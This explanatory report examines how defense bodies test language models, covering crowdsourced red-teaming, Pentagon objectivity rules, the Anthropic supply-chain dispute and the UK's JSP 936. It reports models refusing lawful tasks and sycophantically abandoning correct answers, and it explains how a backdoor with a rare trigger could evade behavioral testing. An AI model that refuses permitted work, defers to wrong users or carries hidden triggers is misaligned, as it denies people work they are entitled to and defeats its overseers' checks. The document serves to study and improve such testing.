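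That requires a count of the attempts that produced no finding. The organizers published no such count, so the attempt figures in this example are invented. The example assumes 200 participants and at most one finding per attempt.

| Total attempts | Attempts per participant | Findings | Share of attempts with a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 | 800 | 40% |
| 20,000 | 100 | 800 | 4% |
| 200,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 0.4% |

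CDAO could have issued the same press release in all three cases. At 40%, a hospital shouldn't use the model at all. At 0.4%, it might accept the model for drafting notes that a doctor checks, though probably not for calculating doses. The last row is unlikely for busy clinicians, because 1,000 attempts at one minute each would take nearly 17 hours. This is a guess about how long the volunteers would keep going, and a log of the conversations would show whether it is right.

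Red-teamers, like adversarial search software, look for failures, so even a complete log doesn't give the failure rate in ordinary work. If testers sort the prompts into types, they can partly correct for this:

rate in normal use = Σ wₖ × rₖ

Here rₖ is the failure rate for prompts of type *k*, and wₖ is the share of such prompts in normal use. Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 attempts were deliberate provocations, of which 700 caused failures, and the other 1,000 were routine requests, of which 100 caused failures. The overall rate is 40%. If only 5% of real requests resemble the provocations, the expected rate in the clinic is 0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 10%, or 13%. The correction works only if the testers' routine requests resemble those of real clinicians, so drawing a random sample of requests from the clinic's own work is safer.

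Unequal effort can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose volunteers tried model A 4,000 times, B 1,200 times and C 400 times, and reported 400, 240 and 160 findings respectively. Model A has the most findings but the lowest failure rate, at 10% compared with 20% for B and 40% for C. Volunteers who can choose their own model may well spend most of their time on the one they find most interesting.

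### Why use a crowd at all

The best reason to crowdsource red-teaming is that specialists notice problems that engineers don't. A flight surgeon would object if a chatbot recommended a sedating antihistamine to a pilot who is due to fly, but a software tester might consider it a good answer about hay fever. In civilian research, *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) describes a 2024 workshop where people with clinical and computing backgrounds looked for realistic prompts that led a model to give harmful answers. The workshop's organizers argue that clinicians can identify weaknesses that developers without clinical training may miss.

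A crowd also helps when nobody knows what to look for. Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, led the medical pilot and called it a "pathfinder" for generating test data. *Operationalizing AI Assurance* (Johnson, 2025) lists a shortage of skilled staff and the immaturity of alignment testing among the conditions his office faces, and it names crowdsourcing as one of the office's three approaches. Crowdsourcing is a reasonable choice because 200 people will bring more kinds of mistakes and assumptions to a chatbot than a test team of five.

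Organizers can even estimate how much a crowd has missed. Suppose they split the volunteers into two groups that work separately. One group finds 60 distinct kinds of failure, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second group found half of what the first group found, so it has probably found about half of everything there is to find:

N ≈ (60 × 50) / 30 = 100

Here N is the estimated number of kinds of failure. The groups together found 80, which leaves about 20 undiscovered. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. It underestimates N when some failures are much easier to find than others, which is likely with chatbots, so 20 is better read as a minimum.

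### Volunteers, instructions and missing data

The medical pilot relied on people who had expressed interest, and they may not behave like the clinicians who would later use the tool. A doctor who volunteers to test a chatbot expects it to fail, while a tired medic at the end of a night shift may not, and may also type shorter and vaguer questions. The Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the team had designed the exercise to minimize selection bias and the plans went through internal and external reviews. Careful design can balance the tasks and models that volunteers work on, but the results still leave out people who never came forward. This self-selection matters much less for finding failures than for estimating how often they occur.

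Effort in the bounty was uneven, with one person submitting 150 findings. He describes sending in dozens of similar ones, which makes sense when prizes depend on points. An organizer who counted each report separately would learn more about his favorite methods than about the range of the model's faults.

The wording of red-teaming instructions also affects how often attacks succeed. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 45 versions of the instructions and had it attack five other models, for 22,500 attacks in total. The attacker and its settings stayed the same, so any differences came from the instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they included explicit definitions of harm. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the risk both worked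 better than descriptions in between.

The attacker was software, so the effects may differ for doctors and nurses. Still, the bounty's brief defined bias explicitly, and a looser brief might have produced a different total from the same chatbot. Feffer and colleagues argue that results are "uninterpretable" without the instructions that produced them. That is fair for a total such as 800, but it goes too far for a single finding, which anyone can check by reading the conversation.

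The spokesperson said the team masked the models' names to prevent bias and keep the data anonymous during the evaluation. Masking is good practice, because a volunteer who dislikes one company might try harder to break its model, but this doesn't explain why the names should stay secret afterward. The case for withholding the prompts is stronger, because CDAO could then use them as an independent test set. It could still publish the number of attempts, the judging rules and the failure rate for each model.

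### From findings to a benchmark

CDAO promised that the medical pilot would lead to benchmark datasets for evaluating future vendors. This would be a good use of the findings, because controlled tests can then measure the failures that a crowd discovers.

In another invented example, a nurse reports that a chatbot offered weaker pain relief to a woman than the nurse would expect for a man. Testers write 400 fictional patient records, each in a male and a female version that are otherwise identical and call for the same treatment. The model recommends stronger relief only for the man in 48 pairs, only for the woman in 12, and the same treatment in the other 340. If the model had no bias, the 60 unequal pairs should split about evenly, and a split at least as lopsided as 48 to 12 would occur by chance about three times in a million. The net difference in favor of men is 36 pairs out of 400,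 or 9 percentage points, and a hospital could set a limit on that difference.

The same records would also suit a paired sycophancy test, with a doctor's wrong diagnosis as the false claim.

Records of failed attempts are also valuable, because successful attacks alone are not enough to estimate how likely a prompt is to make a chatbot give a wrong or biased answer. In a separate contest, Humane Intelligence asked entrants to build a model that estimates this probability, using data from an earlier public red-teaming event.

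It is unclear whether the promised datasets exist. DARPA's *Bias Datasets for the Department of Defense (DoD)*, a call for research, states that there were no DoD-specific datasets for evaluating bias in an AI model. But the call is undated and may have been issued before the pilot, in which case it can't show whether the pilot produced them. In January 2025, CDAO was also producing a playbook to help other parts of the department run crowdsourced tests. It is not known whether the office finished it or held further rounds in 2025 or 2026. In September 2025, Johnson's plans still included crowdsourcing, and he listed red-teaming of frontier AI among his team's activities.

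Neither exercise created a testing requirement. In the bounty announcement, which HSToday reprinted, the department said only that it "may consider" the results as a basis for further research, best practices and policy recommendations. CDAO went further in 2025, saying that the medical findings would play a crucial role in shaping policy. It also said that the two medical uses would follow the required risk management practices if the military fielded them and they fell under OMB M-24-10, a White House budget office memo on AI. The memo would require those practices regardless of the exercise's findings.

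*Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo written after Pete Hegseth became defense secretary in 2025, found that the Defense Department still lacked standardized, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI. It recommends that the department's own experts red-team AI systems before the department awards a contract. Vendors would then have a reason to fix the problems testers find, because they could lose the sale.

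## Pentagon rules on model objectivity and lawful use

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered CDAO, which had run the crowdsourced tests, to write benchmarks for "model objectivity", which in practice mostly means a lack of political slant. He also told the department to stop accepting usage limits from AI developers. That deepened a dispute with Anthropic over what the military may do with its Claude models.

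### What Hegseth ordered

The Department of War (2026) issued a six-page AI strategy memorandum on January 9. In one paragraph, Hegseth wrote that the department must not use models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with their ability to answer truthfully, and that it must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

| Task | Responsible official | Deadline |
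|---|---|---|
| Establish benchmarks for model objectivity as a primary procurement criterion | Head of CDAO | 90 days (April 9, 2026) |
| Put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services | Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment | 180 days (July 8, 2026) |

These duties are binding because the Secretary signed the memorandum. It goes further than any other Pentagon document covered so far in ordering a test of how language models behave. But Hegseth did not define objectivity or set a pass mark. A "primary" criterion should weigh heavily in a purchase, though it doesn't clearly bar the department from buying a model that scores badly.

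It is unclear whether CDAO had published any benchmarks by late 2026, or whether the new contract language was in place by July. CDAO may have finished the benchmarks and kept them private, like an independent test set. In that case, outsiders couldn't check whether the questions are biased unless CDAO published its method and a few sample questions.

Other parts of the Department of War memorandum favor speed over testing. CDAO must arrange for new models to reach the troops within 30 days of public release, and meeting this deadline is also a primary procurement criterion. Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He added that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

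An automated objectivity test could fit this schedule, because software can run thousands of prompts in a day. A trial with real maintenance crews takes longer, and the board could waive that trial unless a law required it.

### The civilian rules on "unbiased" AI

Hegseth's demand for objectivity resembles an earlier rule for the whole federal government. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), as the Federal Register printed it, on July 23, 2025. It tells agencies, including the military departments, to buy only language models that developers built according to two principles:

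- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into the outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

Read literally, the truth-seeking principle covers hallucination and sycophancy as well as politics. A model that agrees with a mechanic's wrong diagnosis isn't being truthful. The neutrality principle is harder to test because it depends partly on the developer's intent, and a tester can measure a slant in the outputs but can't tell from them whether it was deliberate. The order lets vendors meet the transparency part of this principle by providing documents, such as the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation.

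The White House budget office put the order into practice in December 2025 with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The document requires agencies to ask each vendor for an acceptable use policy, summary "cards" about the model, user guides, and a way to report bad outputs. A card may include benchmark scores, but none of these items requires anyone to run a new test.

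Agencies that want more can ask for the results of the vendor's bias evaluations, which Vought says could include "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics". They can also ask which outputs the vendor's filters block and how the model's scores differ between ambiguous and straightforward questions. These requests would be useful, but they are optional, so the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* overstated the memo when it reported that the budget office was directing vendors to measure and disclose political bias.

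Hickok (2026) criticizes the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. This is a serious weakness because vendors that pick their own prompt pairs can leave out topics on which their models do badly. The penalties are stronger. Under the memo, agencies should make compliance a condition of payment, and under the executive order, a vendor that loses its contract for noncompliance must pay for removing its model. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

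The executive order directed the budget office to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems, which include those used in intelligence, military command and weapons. Vought exempted all of them but encouraged agencies to apply the memo to them where practicable. The civilian rules would probably cover a chatbot that drafts emails for Navy accountants but not a model in a command post. Hegseth's memorandum has no such exemption, so it covers national security systems too.

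### How a test with paired prompts would work

Suppose a tester asks a model for the best case for opening all combat jobs to women, and then, in a new conversation, for the best case against it. Nothing else in the prompt changes. Graders score each reply from 0 to 10 for how well it does what the user asked. With *n* such pairs, the simplest measure is the average difference:

slant = (1/n) × Σ (Rᵢ − Lᵢ)

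Here Rᵢ and Lᵢ are the scores for the right-leaning and left-leaning requests in pair *i*. The result is positive if the model gives more help with right-leaning requests and negative if it gives more help with left-leaning ones.

An average of zero can be misleading. Imagine 200 pairs, half about immigration and half about military spending. On immigration, the model scores 8 for left-leaning requests and 5 for right-leaning ones. On military spending, the scores are the other way around. The slant is zero, although the model treated the two sides differently in every pair. Testers would catch this by also averaging the size of each gap, whichever way it points:

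unevenness = (1/n) × Σ |Rᵢ − Lᵢ|

In this case the unevenness is 3 points. Even a fair model would score slightly above zero because of random variation, so testers should average the scores from several runs first.

Graders can also be biased. A conservative may find the conservative essay more convincing, and a language model grader may share the slant of the model it grades. A panel with varied politics would help, as would narrower questions, such as whether the essay gives three relevant arguments or adds a warning the user didn't ask for.

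A more demanding test would also vary the information the model has about the user. A model might appear neutral when the user says nothing about politics but give Democrats and Republicans the answers each group wants to hear. The executive order might permit this, since it allows partisan judgments when the user prompts them.

Whether Hegseth has in effect ordered a dispositional test depends on which benchmarks CDAO chooses. CDAO could measure accuracy by writing 1,000 factual questions about history and economics and reporting the percentage answered correctly. However, the complaints behind the policy are about tendencies. The executive order cites, for example, an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as Vikings, when users asked for pictures of them. The same system might well have answered a factual question about Vikings correctly. A tester has to vary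 the request and compare the results to find this kind of behavior, so a factual quiz would miss much of what the policy is meant to prevent.

### Who decides the correct answer

Paired prompts work best for questions of value, such as who should serve in combat units, where a neutral model ought to help both sides equally. They can give the wrong result on questions of fact. For example, US defense spending has fallen as a share of the economy since the 1960s. If one user asks why it has fallen and another asks why it has risen, a truthful model will answer the first and correct the second, so it would lose points on a test that rewards equal treatment.

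The executive order's two principles can therefore conflict, and under the Department of War memorandum, CDAO must decide which questions are factual. The office answers to political appointees, and the memorandum states that diversity, equity and inclusion have "no place" in the department. All three of the executive order's examples of bias concern race or gender, and all show bias in the same political direction. A benchmark built only from such examples could miss bias in the opposite direction.

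CDAO could reduce this problem by having reviewers with different politics check every question. It could keep a factual question only if the reviewers agree on the answer. This would exclude some of the most contested subjects, where slant matters most, but testers could still use paired prompts on those subjects to check how evenly the model helps people argue opposing sides.

### Refusals of lawful tasks

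Hegseth's memorandum comes closer than any other Pentagon guidance to dealing with value conflict, but it doesn't require anyone to measure refusals. The "any lawful use" clause limits what the vendor can prohibit without changing how the model behaves. GPT-5 Mini, which refused nearly all of the veterans' queries, would refuse just as many under a new contract.

The objectivity benchmarks might also miss this, because a model that refuses to discuss combat jobs would treat both sides the same and score zero for slant and unevenness.

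CDAO could fill the gap with a separate set of lawful military requests and sort the refusals by cause, as FitzGerald's team did. Military lawyers would first need to review the requests and record the circumstances that make each one lawful. For example, helping to track a phone might be lawful for an intelligence unit overseas but unlawful for the same unit at home. Without those details, testers couldn't tell whether a refusal was a fault.

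### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's conflict with Anthropic began over terms of use. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. In the fall of 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon insisted on terms allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

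Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the company's proposals were based on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail. The company also argued that dropping the limits would contradict its values. Testing could help settle whether Claude is reliable enough, if the two sides agreed on an acceptable error rate, but it could not settle the disagreement over values.

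The Pentagon held that a private company should not be able to veto lawful military decisions. In February 2026, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If so, the department wanted the power to decide more than it wanted either use.

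The two sides also disagreed about how the limits would affect operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Amodei said the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

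Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept. When it refused, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon made the designation formal in early March.

### A limit in a contract and a tendency in a model

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Each requires a different check.

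| Layer | What it does | How a buyer can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Shapes how the model tends to respond | Give the model lawful tasks and count refusals |
| Real-time safeguards | Detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene | Test the complete system and record blocked replies |
| Usage policy | Prohibits certain uses by agreement | Read the contract |

The court found that Claude Gov's safeguards only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see, and could not affect the model's behavior. It called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. A tester could therefore prompt Claude Gov extensively without learning what the policy prohibited.

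A contract also won't show every task that a model refuses. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to make the model suitable for the agency's work. Testing the model on a sample of the CDC's own questions first would probably have revealed the problem before staff encountered it.

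A vendor's usage policy can prohibit requests that the law allows. For example, testers might give a model 400 lawful military requests, of which the vendor's policy prohibits 100.

| Lawful requests | Refused | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy allows | 45 | 255 | 300 |
| Policy prohibits | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 85 | 315 | 400 |

Under the original contract, the model refuses 45 of the tasks that the army may give it, or 15%, and answers 60 that the contract prohibits. If the vendor then accepts an "any lawful use" clause, the army may give it all 400 tasks, and the refusal rate rises to 21% although the model has not changed. A commander who assumed that the new clause had removed every obstacle would be wrong about 85 tasks.

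Contractual limits still matter for assurance because a unit that relies on a model needs to know whether the vendor could object to an operation or stop supplying updates. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, supports the Pentagon on this point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. The concern is reasonable, but the department has to address it through contracts and backup suppliers because testing a model can't reveal what its vendor might do.

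### What testing could show about sabotage

Michael's memo justifying the designation went beyond terms of use. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". These claims concern the model and the company's access to it, so they can be at least partly tested.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no support for the claim about access. Anthropic can't reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the model doesn't change on its own. A new version has to replace the old one entirely. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers evaluate the new version before approving it for operational use, testing it with prompts that imitate real work and comparing its behavior with baselines and human responses. Much of this evidence came from an Anthropic executive, but the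 government didn't rebut it and relied on the same account of the testing in its own argument.

So the Pentagon tests the behavior of at least some language models before use, although its published guidance requires very little such testing. The court's description doesn't establish whether the prompts covered slant, sycophancy or refusals, or whether there was a pass mark.

The government later narrowed its argument to the risk that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update. At a hearing in July 2026, its lawyers described AI models as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). They had a point about deliberate sabotage. If testers run *n* independent prompts and see no sabotage, the highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence comes from:

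(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model answers 3,000 test prompts without a failure, its failure rate on similar prompts is probably below 0.1%. But a saboteur could make the bad behavior depend on a rare trigger, such as the name of an operation. If none of the 3,000 prompts contained that name, the testers would not know from this test how the model responds to it.

This problem applies to every vendor's models. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and based its case on a loss of trust in the company. Ordinary slant and refusals are easier to find than sabotage because they appear in response to routine requests. For example, a tester can measure how often a model refuses to plan a supply route, even if they can't rule out a hidden trigger.

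### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon used two procurement laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged the actions in different courts. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation under the first law was unlawful. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that an open disagreement about contract terms was not the covert sabotage the law addresses.

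The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the second law 2 to 1 on September 25. The majority wrote that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They found it reasonable to fear that the company might design the model to refuse work that the Pentagon considered authorized. They held that this law depends on what the company does rather than why, and did not question Anthropic's good intentions.

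The appeals court's reasoning makes the limits developers train into their models legally important. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's rehearing request quotes the majority as reading "otherwise manipulate" in the law to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Nearly every developer trains its models to refuse something, so a broad reading could cover most of the Pentagon's AI suppliers. Measuring refusal rates would help the department decide which of these limits interfere with its work. The results could not prove what a company will do in its next model, but the department could repeat the test before accepting each new version.

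Anthropic asked for the rehearing on October 13. On November 18, the government urged the full court to refuse, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would grant it.

The Pentagon has canceled its contracts with Anthropic and begun removing Claude from its systems, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The appeals court's ruling lets the department continue and bar contractors from using Claude in their work for it. Units that switch to another company's model will need to run their own lawful tasks through it first, because it could refuse more of them than Claude did even if the vendor has accepted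 "any lawful use".

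## The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936

Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936) sets out Britain's main rules on military AI and covers language models, which the Pentagon's operational test manual excludes. All UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) staff must apply the directive throughout a system's life, from early research to disposal. Teams must show that an AI system behaves acceptably in the conditions they designed it for, but they describe those conditions themselves. The directive does not mention hallucination or sycophancy.

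Version 1.1 of JSP 936 dates from November 2024, but *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2024) shows that staff had an internal version by May of that year. Part 1 contains the requirements, and Part 2 is supposed to help staff meet them. A cover note softens Part 1 by describing the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. Under the note, organizations that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will, so a team that has skipped a compulsory test may be able to offer a plan instead of a result.

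### Which language models it covers

The MOD had language models in mind when it wrote the directive. Its *Defence AI Playbook* (2024) already included a case study on them, and JSP 936's examples of systems in scope include language models in human resources applications and AI that helps staff choose a course of action or plan logistics. The general test is whether someone developed or bought the system to meet a specific defense need, so the vehicle-maintenance model would clearly qualify.

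JSP 936 excludes search engines and predictive text on phones. It also excludes common office tools, such as Microsoft's Copilot, but only "where the risk associated with the resulting material is low". That condition makes sense, but it means the same tool can move in and out of scope during a working day. Copilot would be out of scope when a clerk uses it to shorten an email, and arguably in scope when a planner uses it to summarize patrol reports. The model is just as likely to invent facts in either case, and someone has to notice that the use has changed.

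A footnote makes users responsible for checking the output of tools outside JSP 936's scope. This works badly for sycophancy, which is hard for users to catch. The ministry seems to take the same approach more generally. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, November 2026) reported, based on a freedom of information request, that the MOD leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information.

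JSP 936 requires a label on documents and images that AI helped produce. The directive itself carries a note that people and AI worked together on the cover page and foreword. A label warns only the readers of that document, so without a central record the ministry would struggle to find every affected briefing if it learned that a model had been inventing sources for months.

### Five principles, and who accepts the risk

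JSP 936 puts into practice five ethical principles that the MOD announced in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). The right-hand column shows how each principle applies to the maintenance model.

| Principle | What it requires | Question for the maintenance model |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centricity | Assess good and bad effects on people | Who rides in trucks repaired on its advice? |
| Responsibility | Establish clear human responsibility | Who answers for a wrong diagnosis? |
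| Understanding | Ensure that the relevant people understand the system and its outputs | Do mechanics know when it tends to be wrong? |
| Bias and harm mitigation | Reduce the risk of unexpected or unintended biases and harms | Does it serve some users worse than others? |
| Reliability | Show that the system is reliable, robust and secure | Do its answers hold up under pressure? |

A team must assess ethical risks at the start of a project and again after any major change. It then rates each use of AI as minor, moderate, major, severe or critical, based on the likelihood and impact of harm. The organization running the project, such as the Army or the Navy, oversees minor and moderate risks and can delegate that oversight. Major risks need defense-wide oversight, for example by the committees that approve requirements and investments. Severe and critical risks go to the second permanent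 under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers.

The level of approval depends on the residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the planned safeguards work as intended. With a chatbot, the obvious safeguard is a person who checks the answers, but sycophancy weakens it because people are less likely to catch errors that match their own views. Suppose the maintenance model abandons 200 correct answers in favor of mechanics' wrong diagnoses. If the risk assessment assumes that mechanics catch 90% of errors, it would predict that 20 get through. But if mechanics catch just 20% of the errors that match their own diagnoses, 160 would get through. A team that relied on the first figure might rate the risk as minor, in which case nobody senior would review it.

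Each major defense organization must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that its AI projects have appropriate assurance. Its board must also send the second permanent under secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. Project owners must inform the senior officer about AI that is "medium or high risk". But the rating scale has no "medium" or "high" level, so it isn't clear whether every "moderate" project counts.

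*Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the UK Ministry of Defence's report on these officers' first year, says that 17 organizations had one by October 2025, from the Royal Navy to the MOD's police force. It describes the role as strategic and says that the officers don't develop, test or certify AI systems. The tests that project teams chose to run therefore limit how informative the officers' annual statements can be.

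### What teams have to demonstrate

The testing rules in JSP 936 depend on a system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is supposed to work. For a drone's camera, these might include daylight, light rain and a maximum altitude. The table separates what teams must do from what they should do.

| Subject | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before use | Demonstrate the system across its design domain, including boundary conditions and realistic edge cases | Provide evidence that the tests cover enough |
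| Inputs outside the domain | Demonstrate safe behavior | Include such inputs in risk analyses |
| Updates | Test existing and new behavior | Take steps to understand and manage changes in risk |
| Daily use | Monitor performance at an appropriate rate | Have an expert check outputs that support important or risky decisions |
| Users | Involve them in development and testing | Consider how they will learn when to trust the system |

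The requirement to test across the whole domain is the strongest basis for a sycophancy test. If the maintenance team writes in its planning document that mechanics will consult the model with a diagnosis already in mind, and that some of these diagnoses will be wrong, then mistaken mechanics are part of normal use and the team must test for them. If the team describes the domain as "questions about three types of truck", 1,000 neutral questions would probably be enough. The directive permits either description, so the team's wording can determine whether anyone tests the model with users who are wrong.

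One recommendation supports the broader description, saying that risk analyses should include "reasonably predictable behaviours of the entities with which the AI interacts". Mechanics are such entities, and some of them will predictably be wrong. An assurance reviewer could use this recommendation, which is not mandatory, to ask for a paired test.

The MOD is stricter about performance targets. Teams must define them clearly and demonstrate them to a level of confidence that suits the risk of failure. JSP 936 doesn't set the targets, but the confidence requirement would limit how many failures a language model could have in testing. For example, the target might be that the maintenance model abandons fewer than 5% of its correct answers after a false claim. If testers start with 900 correct answers, 5% is 45, but they can accept only about 33 abandoned answers if they want 95% confidence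 that the true rate is below 5%. For 99% confidence, suitable for a riskier use, they can accept about 29. The maintenance model abandoned 200, so it would fail at either level. With only 100 correct answers to start from, testers could accept just one abandoned answer at 95% confidence.

A team can also argue that the AI is no riskier than the person or system it replaces. For sycophancy, the team would have to test people as well. It could ask experienced mechanics the same questions, with and without an officer's wrong opinion, and count how many correct diagnoses they abandon. The model's rate of 22% would be worse than the mechanics' if they abandon 10%, but better if they abandon 30%, which is possible when a private faces a colonel. Even then, the model would still mislead people fairly often.

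JSP 936 says that if an operational system behaves outside its acceptable bounds, staff must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it. Most of the Pentagon's guidance sets no consequence for bad behavior. The rule would apply to a sycophantic chatbot only if the team had set a bound on sycophancy and was measuring it.

The directive leaves the method of assurance to each team. Because AI technologies and development approaches vary so much, the MOD considers it "neither possible nor appropriate" to prescribe how teams should handle the differences between assuring AI and assuring ordinary software. This is reasonable for a document that covers both personnel software and drone swarms, but less convincing for language models alone, because they share well-known tendencies. A short list of behaviors that every team must measure would still leave room for different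 methods and limits.

### Where the text touches on behavioral risks

JSP 936 mentions language models in only five places outside its glossary: a diagram of AI techniques, the human resources example, a warning about false outputs, a remark about energy use, and a passage on research. The last two include advice that teams should minimize environmental impact, and that researchers who use a language model for analysis should disclose this and explain the risk to scientific rigor. Everything else that applies to language models comes from the general rules for AI.

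JSP 936 warns that "credibly incorrect outputs" from generative AI may mislead operators into poor decisions, which describes hallucination well without using the word. "Credibly" matters because an invented bridge closure is dangerous when it looks like the true ones in a summary. But the passage only introduces the subject and doesn't lead to a test. A reviewer would have to combine it with a later rule that teams must analyze the effects of reasonable failure modes and reduce them through design where possible. Since the MOD gives plausible false output as an example of what can go wrong, a team could hardly claim that hallucination isn't a reasonable failure mode. The team could still describe the effects without measuring how often the model hallucinates.

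JSP 936 is firmer on bias, requiring teams to analyze data, learning algorithms and models for unwanted bias that may cause unintended harm. Where harm may arise, they must plan how to monitor and reduce it. They must also consider the harm done by intentional bias. A team that rents a commercial model would have to look for bias in its outputs, for example by comparing its responses to paired personnel files. The directive doesn't set the number of files or a limit on how much the responses may differ.

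The MOD allows for some unpredictability by defining a reliable system as one that meets its intended outcomes within acceptable limits, even if individual outputs vary. For uses with a major risk or above, teams should record why they chose AI over an existing technology and get agreement at the right level. This could help with hallucination by steering teams toward simpler tools, as the prescreening guide in the Pentagon's toolkit does.

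The directive addresses over-reliance without using the term. It describes training as critical for helping users "calibrate their trust", and requires it to cover a wide variety of scenarios, including difficult cases that push people back to older ways of working. Where AI gives advice, teams should identify other sources of information and where they come from, to understand how much influence the AI may have. A mechanic can check a chatbot's advice against a repair manual only if the manual is available outside the chatbot.

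JSP 936 does not cover value conflicts in language models. Its "values" are the UK's democratic values and the ethical principles that suppliers should share, and it has no rule about models that refuse lawful work. A team could cover refusals in its own requirements. For example, if it requires the model to help instructors explain how insurgents hide roadside bombs, a refusal is a failure to meet that requirement, and the team has to test for it. Without such a requirement, the team may not discover the refusal until an instructor uses the model in class.

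### Models from outside suppliers

A model that the MOD buys must meet the directive's requirements with the same level of confidence as one it builds. This is demanding for commercial language models because JSP 936 requires the origin of all training and test data, including third-party data, to be verified and documented. A developer that trained its model on billions of web pages probably can't do this.

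Teams that can't comply with a requirement may adapt it to their case if they assess and manage the extra risk. The MOD also warns that they may need additional assurance capabilities to fill gaps in a supplier's evidence. Behavioral testing is an obvious option because it requires only the model's replies. Teams can use a paired test to check whether the finished model defers to a colonel, although they can't use it to find out where the training data came from.

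Before the MOD uses AI developed outside the UK, the senior officer, through local delegates, must also be satisfied that it meets the five principles. Most leading language models come from American companies, so this check applies to them. An officer with no testing role will depend on the supplier's claims unless someone else runs the tests.

In November 2025, the MOD's *Launching the AI Model Arena* announced a pilot platform for some of this testing. The platform can assess up to 100 models at once, using requirements based partly on JSP 936. The Defence AI Centre, which leads the MOD's technical work on AI, developed it with the British company Advai and a government investment fund, and aimed to have it running by March 2026.

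The platform scores performance, reliability, robustness and security. It has no category for bias, although JSP 936 makes analyzing bias compulsory. Sycophancy could fit under robustness if someone wrote prompts in which the user is mistaken. The platform is meant for choosing promising products, which are tested more thoroughly before deployment. Its omissions therefore matter less than they would in a final test, but they still affect which suppliers reach that stage.

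### Part 2 and the other guidance

Part 2 might contain the missing tests, such as measures of hallucination or sycophancy, but the public can't see it. *Supporting Resources*, a page on an AI ethics training site created with the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), calls it the "Defence AI Ethical Risk Assessment Toolkit" and says it may become publicly available later. For now, the page refers readers who need the toolkit to their contacts at the MOD or Dstl.

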